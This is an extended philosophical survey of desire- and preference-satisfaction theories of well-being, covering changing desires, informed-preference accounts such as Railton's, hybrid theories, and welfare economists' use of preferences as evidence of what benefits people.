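Richard Brandt thought that the idea of maximising desire satisfaction fails because desires change. In a 1979 book, he imagined a six-year-old who decides that he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Nobody planning for the boy's lifelong well-being would give this wish much weight. But if it doesn't count, it is hard to say which of his lifetime's desires do, and how much.

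Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, illustrates the difficulty with two examples. Suppose a man has wanted all his life to hear rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday, but a week before the party he comes to prefer easy listening. If a desire counts for more the longer it lasts, his friends should make him listen to rock and roll, which seems absurd. Now suppose he wants to play pushpin, a trivial children's game, but will lose interest tomorrow and want poetry for the rest of his life. If only his present desires count, a lifetime of pushpin would be better for him than a lifetime of poetry, which seems equally absurd.

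A simple example with two periods shows how much depends on the rule. A woman of 25 must choose between a career at sea and a career ashore, and she can't change course later. She has these desires, with invented strengths:

- At 25, she wants to be at sea now (4) and to be at sea when she is 60 (6).
- At 60, she will want to be ashore by then (5) and to have been ashore when she was young (4).

To keep the sums short, we can add up only the desires each career satisfies. Subtracting the frustrated ones would change the totals but not how the careers rank.

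| Desires that count | Career at sea | Career ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Those she has at 60 | 0 | 9 |
| Those she has at the time they are about | 4 | 5 |
| All of them | 10 | 9 |

A rule that counts only present desires ranks the career at sea above the one ashore when she is 25 and below it when she is 60, although neither career has changed. It is therefore a poor account of which life is better for her. Counting all her desires gives a single answer, but nearly half the score for the career ashore comes from a wish she has about her youth after it is over, and more than half the score for the career at sea comes from a wish about her old age that she will have lost by then.

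Counting a desire only if she has it at the time it is about avoids both problems and gives the right results for the birthday party and the poetry. This is the concurrence requirement that Heathwood used to deal with fame that comes too late. The drawback is that her plans and hopes at 25 do not count unless they last, and her sorrow at 60 about missing her children's early years does not count at all. Heathwood prefers a theory on which people benefit from believing that they are getting what they want. On that theory, looking forward to being an old captain is good for the young woman, whether or not she becomes one.

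Richard Pettigrew (2019) proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that a person making such a choice should give weight to past, present and future selves, though not necessarily equal weight. If the woman gives her desires at 25 a weight of w and her desires at 60 a weight of 1 − w, the sea scores 10w and the shore scores 9(1 − w), so the sea is better if w is more than 9/19, or about 0.47. Pettigrew recognises that this calculation requires a common scale, on which a desire of strength 5 at 60 is as strong as a desire of strength 5 at 25. People who have changed a great deal may have no good way of comparing the strength of their desires at different ages.

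What people come to want can also depend on what they choose. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Krister Bykvist (2006) imagines someone who will wish to be single if they marry and wish to be married if they stay single. Bykvist argues that when you decide whether to choose a life, it is irrelevant how you would feel about it if you never led it. On this view, the person should choose the life they would dislike less while living it. If their dislike of being married would have a strength of 3 and their dislike of being single a strength of 5, they should marry, even though they will regret it.

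These proposals show that a desire theorist can give definite answers when desires change, so Brandt was too pessimistic if he thought no total was possible. But the theorist has to choose among several totals, and the idea that well-being consists in getting what we want is not by itself a reason to choose one over another.

### Being glad afterwards

Even if later regret can count against a choice, Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* that people are often too quick to conclude that later gladness counts in favour of one. Suppose a teenager is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would love the child and be glad she did not wait, but waiting would give her a much better life. Her later gladness would be reasonable, because she would love this particular child, who would not have existed if she had waited. But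 she has no such attachment when she decides, so the gladness she expects does not give her a reason to have a baby now.

If she waits and has a different child at thirty, she will almost certainly be glad of that too, so her gladness isn't evidence that either choice is better. Gladness is more informative when it follows only one of the options. For example, if people who emigrate are usually glad they went, and people who decide to stay often wish they had gone, that is useful evidence for someone deciding whether to emigrate.

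In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) describes choices in which it is even harder to rely on one's later opinion. She imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say they love their new lives and would never go back. They also say you can't understand what it is like until you try. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and changes what matters most to you. She thinks having a first child is transformative for many people.

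We can reasonably take the vampires' word for what their lives are like, but their enthusiasm may not show that those lives are good. They may have discovered something good, or becoming vampires may only have changed their tastes so that they like the result, as the billionaire's pill would. Pettigrew answers that a person can still choose rationally by using what they know about people like themselves to estimate how likely they are to find the new life good or bad. This may be a sensible way to decide, but it relies on how people judge the new life once they are living it, and so assumes that their changed tastes are the right ones to go by.

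Paul suggests that we ask whether we want to find out what the new life would be like and who we would become. Someone who wants to find out has a reason to go ahead that does not depend on predicting how much they will enjoy the new life. They still don't know whether it will be better for them.

### When rejecting a preference is evidence of harm

Much depends on why a person rejects a preference. A smoker who says that she coughs all night and can't climb the stairs would mind this damage whatever anyone thought of smoking. *wanting to want*, a forum discussion on the website LessWrong, describes Larry, who grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong. He is repelled by his attraction to his neighbour Ted and desperately wants to be rid of it. One reply suggests that Larry really wants to do the right thing but is mistaken about what that is. If he came to believe that there was nothing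 wrong with being gay, he would have no reason to reject his desire.

Pressure can be harder to detect than shame, because a person may sincerely repeat other people's objections. It helps to know whether they still reject the desire in private, or after moving away from those who disapprove of it. Paying to be free of a desire is better evidence that someone rejects it than saying they dislike it, but it is not conclusive. Some gay people have paid for treatment meant to change their sexual orientation, and they may have done so because they wanted their parents to accept them.

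The timing of a preference can also help show whether it reflects what a person cares about. If a man resolves every morning to stop drinking and changes his mind only when he has a glass in front of him, his resolution probably reflects what he cares about. If a woman wants to give up painting only when she is exhausted or depressed, her wish to quit probably does not. She may say with complete conviction in February that painting has wasted her life, and be happily painting again in April.

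Regret is most informative when people have experienced both options and would not have regretted the alternative too. A former drinker who has been sober for five years and would not go back knows a good deal about both ways of living, whereas a lawyer who wishes she had been a musician has experienced only the law and may be comparing her actual career with an idealized career in music.

Some regret reflects only a change of taste. A woman who spent her twenties following a band around the country may find their records unbearable at fifty and regret having followed them. She enjoyed the concerts, made friends at them and did herself no lasting damage. Buying a ticket now would waste her money, but the concerts were probably as good for her as she thought at the time.

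## Whether the preferences of a better-informed self would do better

A smoker who says at sixty that she would never have started may mean that she now knows what emphysema is like. If she had known at sixteen, she might not have wanted the first cigarette. Many harmful preferences depend on ignorance in this way, so the desire theory could perhaps be repaired by counting only what people would want if they knew what they were choosing. Philosophers had spent more than a century refining this idea as an account of well-being before Gabriel considered informed preferences as one of six standards for AI. He thinks a machine that followed them could still do harm.

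### From Sidgwick to Railton

Sidgwick considered the view that a person's good is what they would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The forecast has to be emotional because people can misjudge how they will feel, as the assistant professors did about tenure. According to Heathwood, Sidgwick did not accept this view in the end, but it inspired John Rawls. Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

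This repair probably excludes the desire for the cherry pie. A restriction to basic desires would not exclude it, because the eater wants the pie for its own sake.

In 1979 Richard Brandt turned Sidgwick's forecast into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Murphy quotes his description of it as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information". Brandt called a desire irrational if it could not survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts. The repetition matters because hearing a fact once often doesn't change a desire. A man bitten by a dog as a child may know that his neighbour's old spaniel is harmless and still want to cross the road to avoid it. By Brandt's test, his desire is irrational if it would disappear after he repeatedly and vividly called the facts to mind.

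People may not benefit from getting what they would want if they were better informed. James Griffin points out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but being served it now would not benefit him, because he hasn't acquired the taste. A theory that bases his well-being on the desires he would have if informed implies that the caviar would benefit him.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this result by asking what an informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. He calls the actual person A and the informed one A+. A+ knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, has unlimited powers of imagination, and never chooses the wrong means to an end. The question is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. The informed Griffin may love caviar and still want the actual Griffin to order the soup. Railton's own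 reason for asking this was similar. A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to look for some.

Railton's main example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, although Lonnie finds them distasteful. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and recovers. Railton says that Tad feels better because his wants matched his interests more closely than Lonnie's did, whether through knowledge or luck.

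Even the revised question faces an objection. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that an informed self could not want you to want something it would be irrational for you to want. Suppose a thirsty woman finds a bottle labelled as bleach, but her informed self knows that it contains water. Unless the informed self can tell her this, wanting her to want a drink from it means wanting her to be reckless, even though the water would do her good. Railton could reply that what matters is what the informed self would want her to get, whatever she has reason to believe. That seems right, but it moves the theory further from what she herself could want for good reasons.

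### Whether anyone could survey every possible life

Choosing between lives seems to take far more information than choosing between milk and water, which takes one or two facts. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives, including what it would be like to live them. If some experiences teach us things we can't learn any other way, as L. A. Paul says of becoming a parent, then an adviser who has only read about a life is not fully informed about it.

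*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that no such adviser is possible. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's paper, distinguishes two ways the adviser might experience the different lives. A serial adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. An amnesiac adviser forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end.

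The serial adviser cannot have some of the experiences. A woman who has spent her whole life on a small island may never have thought of living anywhere else. An adviser who remembers forty careers on three continents can live on the island, but can't find out what it is like to know nothing else. Each life may also change how the next one feels. If advisers who lived the same lives in different orders gave different advice, the theory would need a reason to follow one rather than another. Railton suggested that we could work out what A+ would want by changing A's beliefs a few at a time, but he admitted that this assumes the order makes no difference.

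Amnesia solves the problem of order, but it leaves the adviser with two conflicting verdicts once both memories return. The adviser thought the island was the best place on earth while living there, but while living in Paris thought it would be a prison. Each verdict was shaped by the life the adviser was living at the time. To choose between them, the adviser needs a third outlook, and it isn't clear why that outlook should have the final say.

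Defenders have answered that this is too demanding. Stephen Campbell proposed in 2006 that the adviser compare lives two at a time, and argued that a ranking can be accurate without being precise, as when people compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa, also in 2006, argued that an adviser can assess a life without adopting its viewpoint. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests that if equally well-informed advisers disagree about two lives, neither life is better. Railton also allowed that several options could be equally good.

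Campbell's reply would satisfy anyone who just wants good advice. It is less useful for defending the constitutive claim that the adviser's preferences are what make one life better than another. If that claim is true, there is nothing for those preferences to be slightly wrong about, so the adviser's ranking cannot be merely roughly accurate. The suggestion that some lives are incomparable avoids this difficulty, because it implies that when advisers disagree about two lives, there is no further fact about which is better. But if advisers disagreed about most large choices, the theory would give little guidance on whether to emigrate or have children.

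### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

Loeb (1995) objected that a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the actual person that it is hard to see how the counterpart's wishes, even those on the person's behalf, could bear on that person's good. Nobody could learn everything relevant in one lifetime, and anyone who tries to imagine having done so is imagining somebody with a very different mind.

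Much less information can have a similar effect. William Lauinger, in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, imagines an open, trusting man whose wife has been having an affair with his best friend for years. The man's informed self learns this and may become guarded and suspicious. He may then want the actual man to keep people at a distance, which would make the actual man miserable. Railton wants to keep everything about A except his beliefs as constant as possible, but people's beliefs affect their character. Railton compares this problem to a measurement that disturbs the thing it measures, and thinks it calls for caution rather than scepticism.

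The adviser might also despise the person. Heathwood imagines an informed self who thinks, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". Railton asks the adviser to imagine being in the person's position, which offers some protection because people usually want things to go well for them in any position they might occupy. It doesn't rule the case out, because some people sincerely say that they would rather die than become senile, or even boring. Requiring the adviser to want what is good for the person would make the theory circular, since it would define a person's good as whatever someone who wants that person's good would want for them.

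Rosati makes a different point about authority. She argues, according to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that full-information theories identify a person with their present motivations, which may conflict with their ideals. A timid man may admire courage and want to become brave. If his informed self knows more but is just as timid, it may recommend a quiet life in a small office, and the man may reasonably ask why he should listen to someone as timid as he is. Beaulieu answers that the man's admiration for courage is also one of his motivations, so his informed self will share it. This helps, but more facts may not settle how much weight the admiration should have against the fear.

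None of this affects Lonnie's case, because his adviser needs to know only about dehydration and can otherwise be exactly like him. The objections of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb get stronger as the adviser learns more. They therefore count most against theories that require *full* information, as Murphy noticed, and a theory that required less might avoid them.

### Ends that survive the facts, and answers that assume the good

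Knowing more also may not make someone want better things, as Gabriel argued by appealing to Hume. The grass counter, for example, already knows that he could be doing mathematics, and he still prefers to count grass. Lauinger adds the case of a Ku Klux Klan member who wants black people to suffer. If the man's racism depends on false claims about what black people are like, learning the facts may end it. But he may have been taught as a small child to see black people as simply inferior, and the facts may not change that evaluation.

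Brandt's repeated, vivid exposure to the facts could change people's desires more than a list of facts would, but it can also remove desires that are good for them. A patient who watched film after film of knee surgery might, out of squeamishness, stop wanting an operation that would let her walk without pain, and her desire for it would then fail Brandt's test.

Railton accepts that informed people might have interests that others find repulsive. He would rather call cruelty immoral and philistine tastes ugly than insist that they can never be part of anyone's good. Some people may by nature need unappetising things to flourish, and he thinks it would be wishful thinking to assume otherwise. The philosopher David Brink disagrees. He thinks an intellectually and emotionally shallow life is worse for someone with normal abilities, even if they would choose it after ideal deliberation.

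A defender could answer Brink by including evaluative facts in the adviser's information. An adviser who knew that shallow lives are bad for people would presumably not recommend one. But the adviser would then want a deeper life for the person because it was better, and it would be better whatever the adviser wanted, so the theory would no longer explain what makes a life good. Informed desire theories therefore usually restrict the adviser to non-evaluative facts, which means they still face the counterexamples of Brink's shallow life and the Klansman.

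In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why a desire theorist should want to correct anyone's desires. We keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, it makes sense to inform people before consulting their desires if desires track what is good for them, but it is harder to see why we should correct desires if they *make* things good.

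One reason to consult a better-informed self is that people often want a thing as they imagine it, which can differ from the thing they would get. Someone may want a pie without knowing that it will make her throat swell. Telling her this ensures that we consult her attitude to the actual pie. This is a good reason to tell people what they are choosing, but a weaker reason to tell them everything else, such as how they would feel about forty careers they will never have.

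Railton answers that Lonnie's need for clear liquids comes from facts about his body, tastes and situation. These facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to have the liquids, just as the physics of a uranium sample explains why an ideally informed physicist would expect a certain rate of decay. The adviser would then track independent facts, as Enoch's watch tracks the time, and it makes sense to want him well informed. But there are countless facts about Lonnie's body, and on Railton's theory any of them is a fact about his *good* only because it would move an informed Lonnie to want something for himself. The physicist's expectations don't help make uranium decay. Railton's reply works well for dehydration, where almost everyone wants to recover, but less well where two people with the same information would want opposite things.

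### Recovering true preferences from mistaken choices

Economists face a version of the same problem whenever people choose badly. The economist Dmitry Taubinsky describes behavioural welfare economics as a search for ways to assess well-being when people make mistakes, or when even their informed judgements may not form coherent preferences. A common method is to observe people's choices, identify the errors that affected them, and work out what people would have chosen without those errors. Economists then treat these purified preferences as the standard of benefit. Allcott and colleagues did something like this when they estimated how much time people would spend on social media if they had no self-control problems.

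The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that the method assumes an "inner rational agent". It treats a human being as a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychology, whose real preferences would appear if we removed the faults. They say there is no general reason to think anyone has such an agent inside them.

Suppose a woman takes cake or fruit depending on which the canteen puts at the front. She knows how both taste and what both will do to her waistline. She may have no underlying preference between them, because seeing the cake may make her want cake and seeing the fruit may make her want fruit. Correcting her reasoning would not reveal such a preference, because she hasn't reasoned badly. Ron's case is different because he wanted to get well before anyone told him which medicine worked.

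Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method in 2009 that does not rely on hidden preferences. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a man will pay up to £4 for a mug that a shop displays among cheap mugs, and up to £7 for the same mug among expensive ones. At £3 he buys it in either display, and at £8 he never does. Between £4 and £7 his choice depends on the display, so economists cannot use the method to tell whether buying the mug makes him better off. They can still conclude that the mug is worth between £4 and £7 to him.

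This caution leaves some cases undecided where an answer would be useful. The man who spends the rent money chooses on Thursday to stay at home and on Friday to go out, so neither option counts as unambiguously better. In later work, Bernheim lets economists discount a choice as a mistake, but only if the person misunderstood the options and the information available to them contradicted that misunderstanding. This man understands what Saturday will be like, so neither of his choices can be discounted. Bernheim concedes that his approach may not distinguish much between options when people constantly choose inconsistently. Even a consistent choice may not show what is good for the chooser, as with the mother who takes a second job.

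### Fumagalli's moderately informed preferences

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, thinks critics have tended to treat two theories as one. *Ideal* preferences are the ones people would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning, and he agrees that a theory based on these is untenable. *Informed* preferences are the ones people can form by judging carefully from accurate information about their options. They may be incomplete and even partly inconsistent. How much a person needs to know depends on who they are and what they are choosing, so someone buying a kettle needs to know less than someone buying a house.

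This avoids much of what troubled Sobel, Rosati and Loeb. A house buyer can read the survey and walk round the neighbourhood without having lived every possible life. She is still recognisably the same person, and has no reason to despise her earlier self for knowing less.

Fumagalli then answers five objections. One is that informed preferences require an inner rational agent. He replies that his conditions apply to the preferences themselves, not to the psychological process that produced them. We can check whether a preference depends on accurate information and fits with the person's other preferences without assuming that the preference was hidden inside them all along. He cites Bernheim and Rangel's method as an example.

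Critics also say that economists can't work out what people's informed preferences are. Fumagalli answers that people are rarely inconsistent enough to make this impossible. Economists can often start from the choices that are consistent and ask people about the rest. Suppose a collector prefers print A to print B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for each exchange she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up £3 poorer with the same print. Experiments show that people who notice such circles in their choices are often willing to revise them. Researchers can also test whether people understood a choice, or track their eyes to see whether they looked at all the options.

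The third objection is that even an informed preference for something doesn't make it good for the person. Fumagalli replies that preference theorists can accept that other things matter too. For example, getting what we want may benefit us partly through the satisfaction we feel. He accepts that philosophers disagree about self-sacrifice and about preferences that are satisfied without the person ever knowing, but he says that many cases are uncontested and that rival theories have disputed cases too.

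The other two objections concern the notion of preference. Some economists use the word for patterns of choice and others for mental attitudes, and critics want them to settle on one meaning. Fumagalli thinks different meanings suit different purposes, provided that researchers can defend the one they use. Johanna Thoma and others would replace preferences with the more basic desires that underlie them. Fumagalli replies that economists can distinguish basic from less basic preferences without abandoning preferences, and that basic desires may be too vague to determine what is better for someone.

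His answers to the first two objections are convincing. Economists can learn something about what people want even without a complete ranking. Infante and his colleagues are right that the woman in the canteen may have no true preference between cake and fruit, but a theorist who expects only partial consistency can accept this and still say that she would be worse off with neither.

The reply to the third objection is much weaker. Fumagalli says that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences "tends to yield individuals higher welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed ones. This can be a discovery only if we can measure welfare separately from informed preferences. If welfare just is the satisfaction of informed preferences, the claim can't show that the theory is true. Pointing to uncontested cases doesn't help either, because a single real counterexample would refute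 the constitutive claim. Rival theories have disputed cases too, but that isn't enough of a defense, since they are often different cases. A hedonist, for example, can easily explain why Parfit gains nothing from a recovery he never hears about.

If we relax the demand for information, we also have to decide which missing facts matter. Suppose the house buyer knows about the roof, the drains and the school, but not that the man next door plays the drums at night, and that she would not want the house if she knew. If her present preference is informed enough, the theory implies that the house is good for her, at least until she hears him. If it isn't, we need to know why the drums matter and the colour of his curtains doesn't. A preference theorist can answer that the drums would make the buyer miserable only by explaining why misery is bad for her in terms of what she wants. The theorist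 could instead say that only facts that would change the buyer's mind matter, but we can't know which facts those are until we have considered them all, which takes us back towards the fully informed self.

Fumagalli concludes that economists and philosophers are justified in relying on informed preferences, though he doesn't claim that this is the only plausible approach to welfare. His arguments give good reason to use informed preferences when assessing policies, but they do little to settle whether well-being consists in satisfying them.

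### Adding an objective condition

If information can't guarantee that people want what is good for them, we could add the requirement that what they want be good for them. Some economists would accept part of this. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the presumption in favour of people's own choices should be rebuttable on welfare grounds, because the ends people choose may make their lives go worse. For instance, their choices might lead them to die early without gaining enough in return on any plausible account of welfare.

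Most philosophers who want such a condition also want to keep the idea that attracts people to desire theories, that nothing can be good for someone if it doesn't appeal to them at all. Philosophers call this the engagement requirement, or internalism about a person's good. Rosati defends it, and Lauinger finds it very hard to give up. He considers the obvious counterexample, a patient who says that a foul medicine was good for her although she didn't want it. He replies that the medicine was good for her only as a means to health, which she did want.

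Sarch (2010) argues that we should not believe even the modest version of the requirement, which says that a thing can benefit people only if they are *capable* of caring about it. He examines five independent arguments Rosati gives for it and finds that all of them fail. If he is right, the requirement still has its intuitive appeal, but someone who doesn't share the intuition has no reason to accept it.

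Hybrid theories combine both demands. On Lauinger's version, something is part of a person's well-being only if it meets two conditions. It must be an instance of a basic good, such as health, friendship, knowledge, accomplishment, pleasure or the experience of beauty, and the person must want it or at least want that kind of good. A song you have never heard can benefit you because you want to hear beautiful things. Other people's suffering is not a basic good, so the Klansman gains nothing from it as such. The number of blades counted is not a basic good either, though the grass counter may still gain the pleasure of counting them.

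Someone who believes that certain things are good for us whether or not we want them will object that this gives desire too much power. If someone stops wanting to be healthy, health stops being part of their well-being, which seems absurd. Lauinger replies that almost nobody lacks these desires. People spend much of their lives pursuing friends, health and achievements, and he thinks the best explanation is a general, stable desire for each, which they rarely notice. He would say that a recluse wants friendship but fears being hurt, that a depressed student who stays in bed wants to accomplish something but feels dreadful and expects to fail, and that a woman with anorexia wants to be thin within the healthy range but believes she is heavier than she is.

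These descriptions are often plausible, but Lauinger starts by assuming that everyone has the desires and resolves doubts about each case in favor of that assumption. Someone can have such a desire without feeling it or acting on it, so it is hard to say what would count as lacking it. The looser the notion of desire, the less his theory differs from an objective list. He welcomes this because he hopes to persuade people who believe in such lists. But the theory implies that friendship engages even a recluse who feels nothing for other people, and this may not reassure him.

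Lauinger allows one real exception, some severely autistic people who, he believes, have neither the desire nor the capacity for friendship. He concludes that friendship is not part of their well-being, since nobody can benefit from a good they cannot take part in. His evidence is mainly a psychologist's description of how some autistic children respond to their parents and peers, which is weak evidence of what they want or could come to enjoy. An observer who judged only by behaviour would have misunderstood Donna Williams, an autistic writer whom Lauinger himself quotes. She often turned down invitations out of fear, but wrote to her doctor that she wanted "to make real friendships".

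The harder case for Lauinger is a person who could enjoy friendship but truly doesn't want it. He refuses to consider kinds of people we have no evidence of, which is reasonable if the question is how his theory applies to actual lives. But a theory of what well-being consists in must also be true of possible people, for the reason Parfit gave against desire theorists who dismissed imaginary cases.

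Hybrid theorists also have to decide how specific a desire must be. The villagers whose government persuaded them to cherish a life without reading do not want books. They may still want knowledge, since they learn songs, study the weather and ask travellers for news. On Lauinger's theory, that general desire is enough for reading to benefit them. A hybrid theorist who required them to want reading itself would have to say that schools would do them no good until they changed their minds.

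## Preferences as evidence of what benefits people

A government has to decide whether to build those schools even though philosophers disagree about well-being. Economists usually advise it with cost-benefit analysis, which measures how much people would gain from a project by how much they would be willing to pay for it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, accept that this method seems to mistake preference satisfaction for welfare. They agree with critics that the two differ, because people's preferences can rest on false beliefs or aim at something besides their own good. But they think economists can keep using preferences as evidence of welfare.

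### Three conditions for trusting a choice

Hausman thinks choices are evidence of what is good for people only in certain circumstances. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets these out as three conditions:

1. People have true beliefs about the options open to them.
2. They are competent judges of what is good for them.
3. They choose with their own good in view.

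Suppose a woman's drink contains arsenic. If she meets all three conditions, she will not drink it. She might drink it if she did not know what arsenic was, which breaks the first condition. She might drink it because distress had wrongly convinced her that she would be better off dead, which breaks the second. Or she might drink it, understanding her situation perfectly, because only her death would persuade the authorities that the water supply of millions of people was poisoned. This breaks the third condition, because she would not be choosing for her own good.

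Most of the harmful or unhelpful preferences in earlier sections break one of these conditions.

| Condition | How it fails | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | The person misunderstands an option | Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine |
| Competent judgement | The person misjudges how good an option will be for them | The people who chose the longer cold-water trial |
| Own good in view | The person is aiming at something else | The mother who took a second job; the driver who thought he deserved to suffer |

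The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2004) gives an example of the first failure in which the person's false belief is about himself. John trains as a philosopher and finds out too late that he is not good enough, so a successful career in philosophy was never one of his options.

Adapted preferences can violate any of the three conditions. A woman who has never heard that her village could have clean water lacks a true belief about her options. A woman who has heard this but thinks dirty water does her no harm misjudges what is good for her. A third woman may know that clean water is possible and that dirty water harms her, yet still put her family first, like the women Sen described who answered questions about their own welfare by talking about their families.

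Weakness of will is harder to classify. Hersch says that a smoker who knows she would be better off quitting, but carries on, breaks the third condition. That is slightly odd, because she may be aiming only at her own good. Her purchases are still poor evidence of what benefits her, even though she has the facts and judges them correctly, and this is what matters for an economist.

Economists need the third condition because of what they mean by "preference". Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, interprets a preference as a total comparative evaluation, one that covers everything that matters to the person. In everyday speech, a man might say he would prefer to stay in bed but has promised to help a friend move house. If he gets up because keeping his promise matters more to him, then in the economist's sense he prefers to help. Hausman thinks a preference theory of welfare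 has to use the economist's sense, because a theory that used the everyday sense would imply that people are always worse off when they do their duty against their preferences.

An economist could avoid the third condition by defining a preference as a ranking of options by how much the person expects to benefit from them. People would then, by definition, prefer whatever they thought was best for them. But the economist could no longer assume that people choose what they prefer, since the man who got out of bed may have expected to benefit more from staying in it.

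### Judging the conditions without a theory of well-being

Hausman argues that economists can use platitudes to judge whether people are competent judges of their own good, even though this seems to require an independent account of what is good for them. Nearly everyone agrees that enjoyment makes people's lives better and illness makes them worse, and an economist can rely on this without knowing why it is true. If people in some town knowingly paid extra for food that made them ill, we could conclude that their judgement was faulty or that they were after something other than their own good.

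Hersch interprets Hausman as using platitudes to find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, because platitudes may otherwise seem to make preferences unnecessary. If everybody agrees that illness is bad for people, a government can prevent illness without studying what anyone chooses. But no platitude settles whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. If parents choose sensibly between warm and cold coats, where we can check their judgement, we have some reason to trust them about fabrics, where we can't.

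This is reasonable, provided that the new case resembles the old ones. Parents' good judgement about coats is weak evidence of good judgement about pensions or cancer treatments. They buy coats often and soon find out whether their children are cold, but they buy a pension or choose a cancer treatment perhaps once, and may never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the defence is incomplete. Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence of well-being, or that they are in some other sense our best evidence of it. These are different tasks because the best available evidence may still be unreliable, as when the only witness to a robbery is too short-sighted for a jury to rely on.

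Sarch's demand seems fair. Hausman and McPherson say that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of those interests. This is very plausible, but mainly because it already assumes that people judge well. An economist who surveys commuters on what they would pay for a new railway also needs to know how often commuters meet these conditions.

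### Rival measures

Hersch's own objection is that the same reasoning supports measures that compete with preferences. Governments can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, record their feelings during the day, or measure things such as literacy and life expectancy. Each of these is good evidence in some conditions, and we can use platitudes to judge roughly which ones. For example, researchers have found that people report being much happier with their lives as a whole just after finding a dime on a photocopier. We all know that a dime makes almost no difference to anyone's life, so we can disregard those answers. But we think people usually have a fair idea of how their lives are going.

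This causes no difficulty when the measures agree, but they sometimes disagree on important questions. In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported that richer people within a country tend to be happier, but that the link between income and happiness is much weaker across countries and over time. Other economists dispute his finding. If he is right, a government that measures well-being by what people can buy will give growth a much higher priority than one that measures it by what people say about their lives. Similarly, patients' later judgements of a colonoscopy hardly depend on how long it lasted (the correlation is 0.03), so a hospital that follows their preferences may choose a procedure with more total pain.

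Hersch concludes that in such cases policy-makers must adopt a theory of well-being, choose a measure for practical reasons, or give up trying to promote well-being. Hausman has argued that economists should favor preferences over happiness, partly because "happiness" is ambiguous and partly because there are serious objections to identifying welfare with happiness. The second reason doesn't help against Hersch's conclusion, because Hausman also rejects identifying welfare with preference satisfaction and doesn't think this makes preferences bad evidence.

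Hersch's three choices may be too few, though. When two measures of well-being conflict, we can sometimes tell which is less reliable. In the colonoscopy case, we know that people neglect duration when they remember pain, and almost everyone wants less pain, so the patients' preferences are the evidence to doubt. This requires some knowledge of psychology, but no theory of well-being beyond the platitude that pain is bad. It is much harder to say which measure to doubt when people pursue higher incomes that don't make them happier. They may be wrong about what money will do for them, or they may want it for things that a question about happiness doesn't measure, such as sending a daughter to university.

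### How often people choose what they think will make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave 2,699 Americans pairs of imaginary options and asked which option they thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose. Some people answered both questions, and others only one. In one pair, a job paying $80,000 a year allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while a job paying $140,000 allowed only 6. The participants were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University.

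On average, people who said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier gave the same answer 83 per cent of the time. In Denver, 87 per cent did so for two jobs, one offering more money and the other more sleep. Another 12 per cent expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1 per cent expected to be happier with more money but would take the sleep. In all seven pairs that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

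Students' choices matched their expectations about happiness most often when the choice was trivial. When choosing between an apple and an orange, 95 per cent of the students who expected one to make them happier would choose that one. The match was much weaker for a choice between following a passion and pursuing a practical career. Of the students who expected a difference in happiness, 35 per cent would choose the practical career even though they thought following their passion would make them happier. Only 3 per cent would follow their passion despite expecting the practical career to make them happier.

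When asked about any such reversals they might have made, only 7 per cent of the students said they were mistakes, and 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against their family's, or short-term happiness against later success. The researchers also asked how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped to predict what students would choose, but each did so much less well than the student's own happiness.

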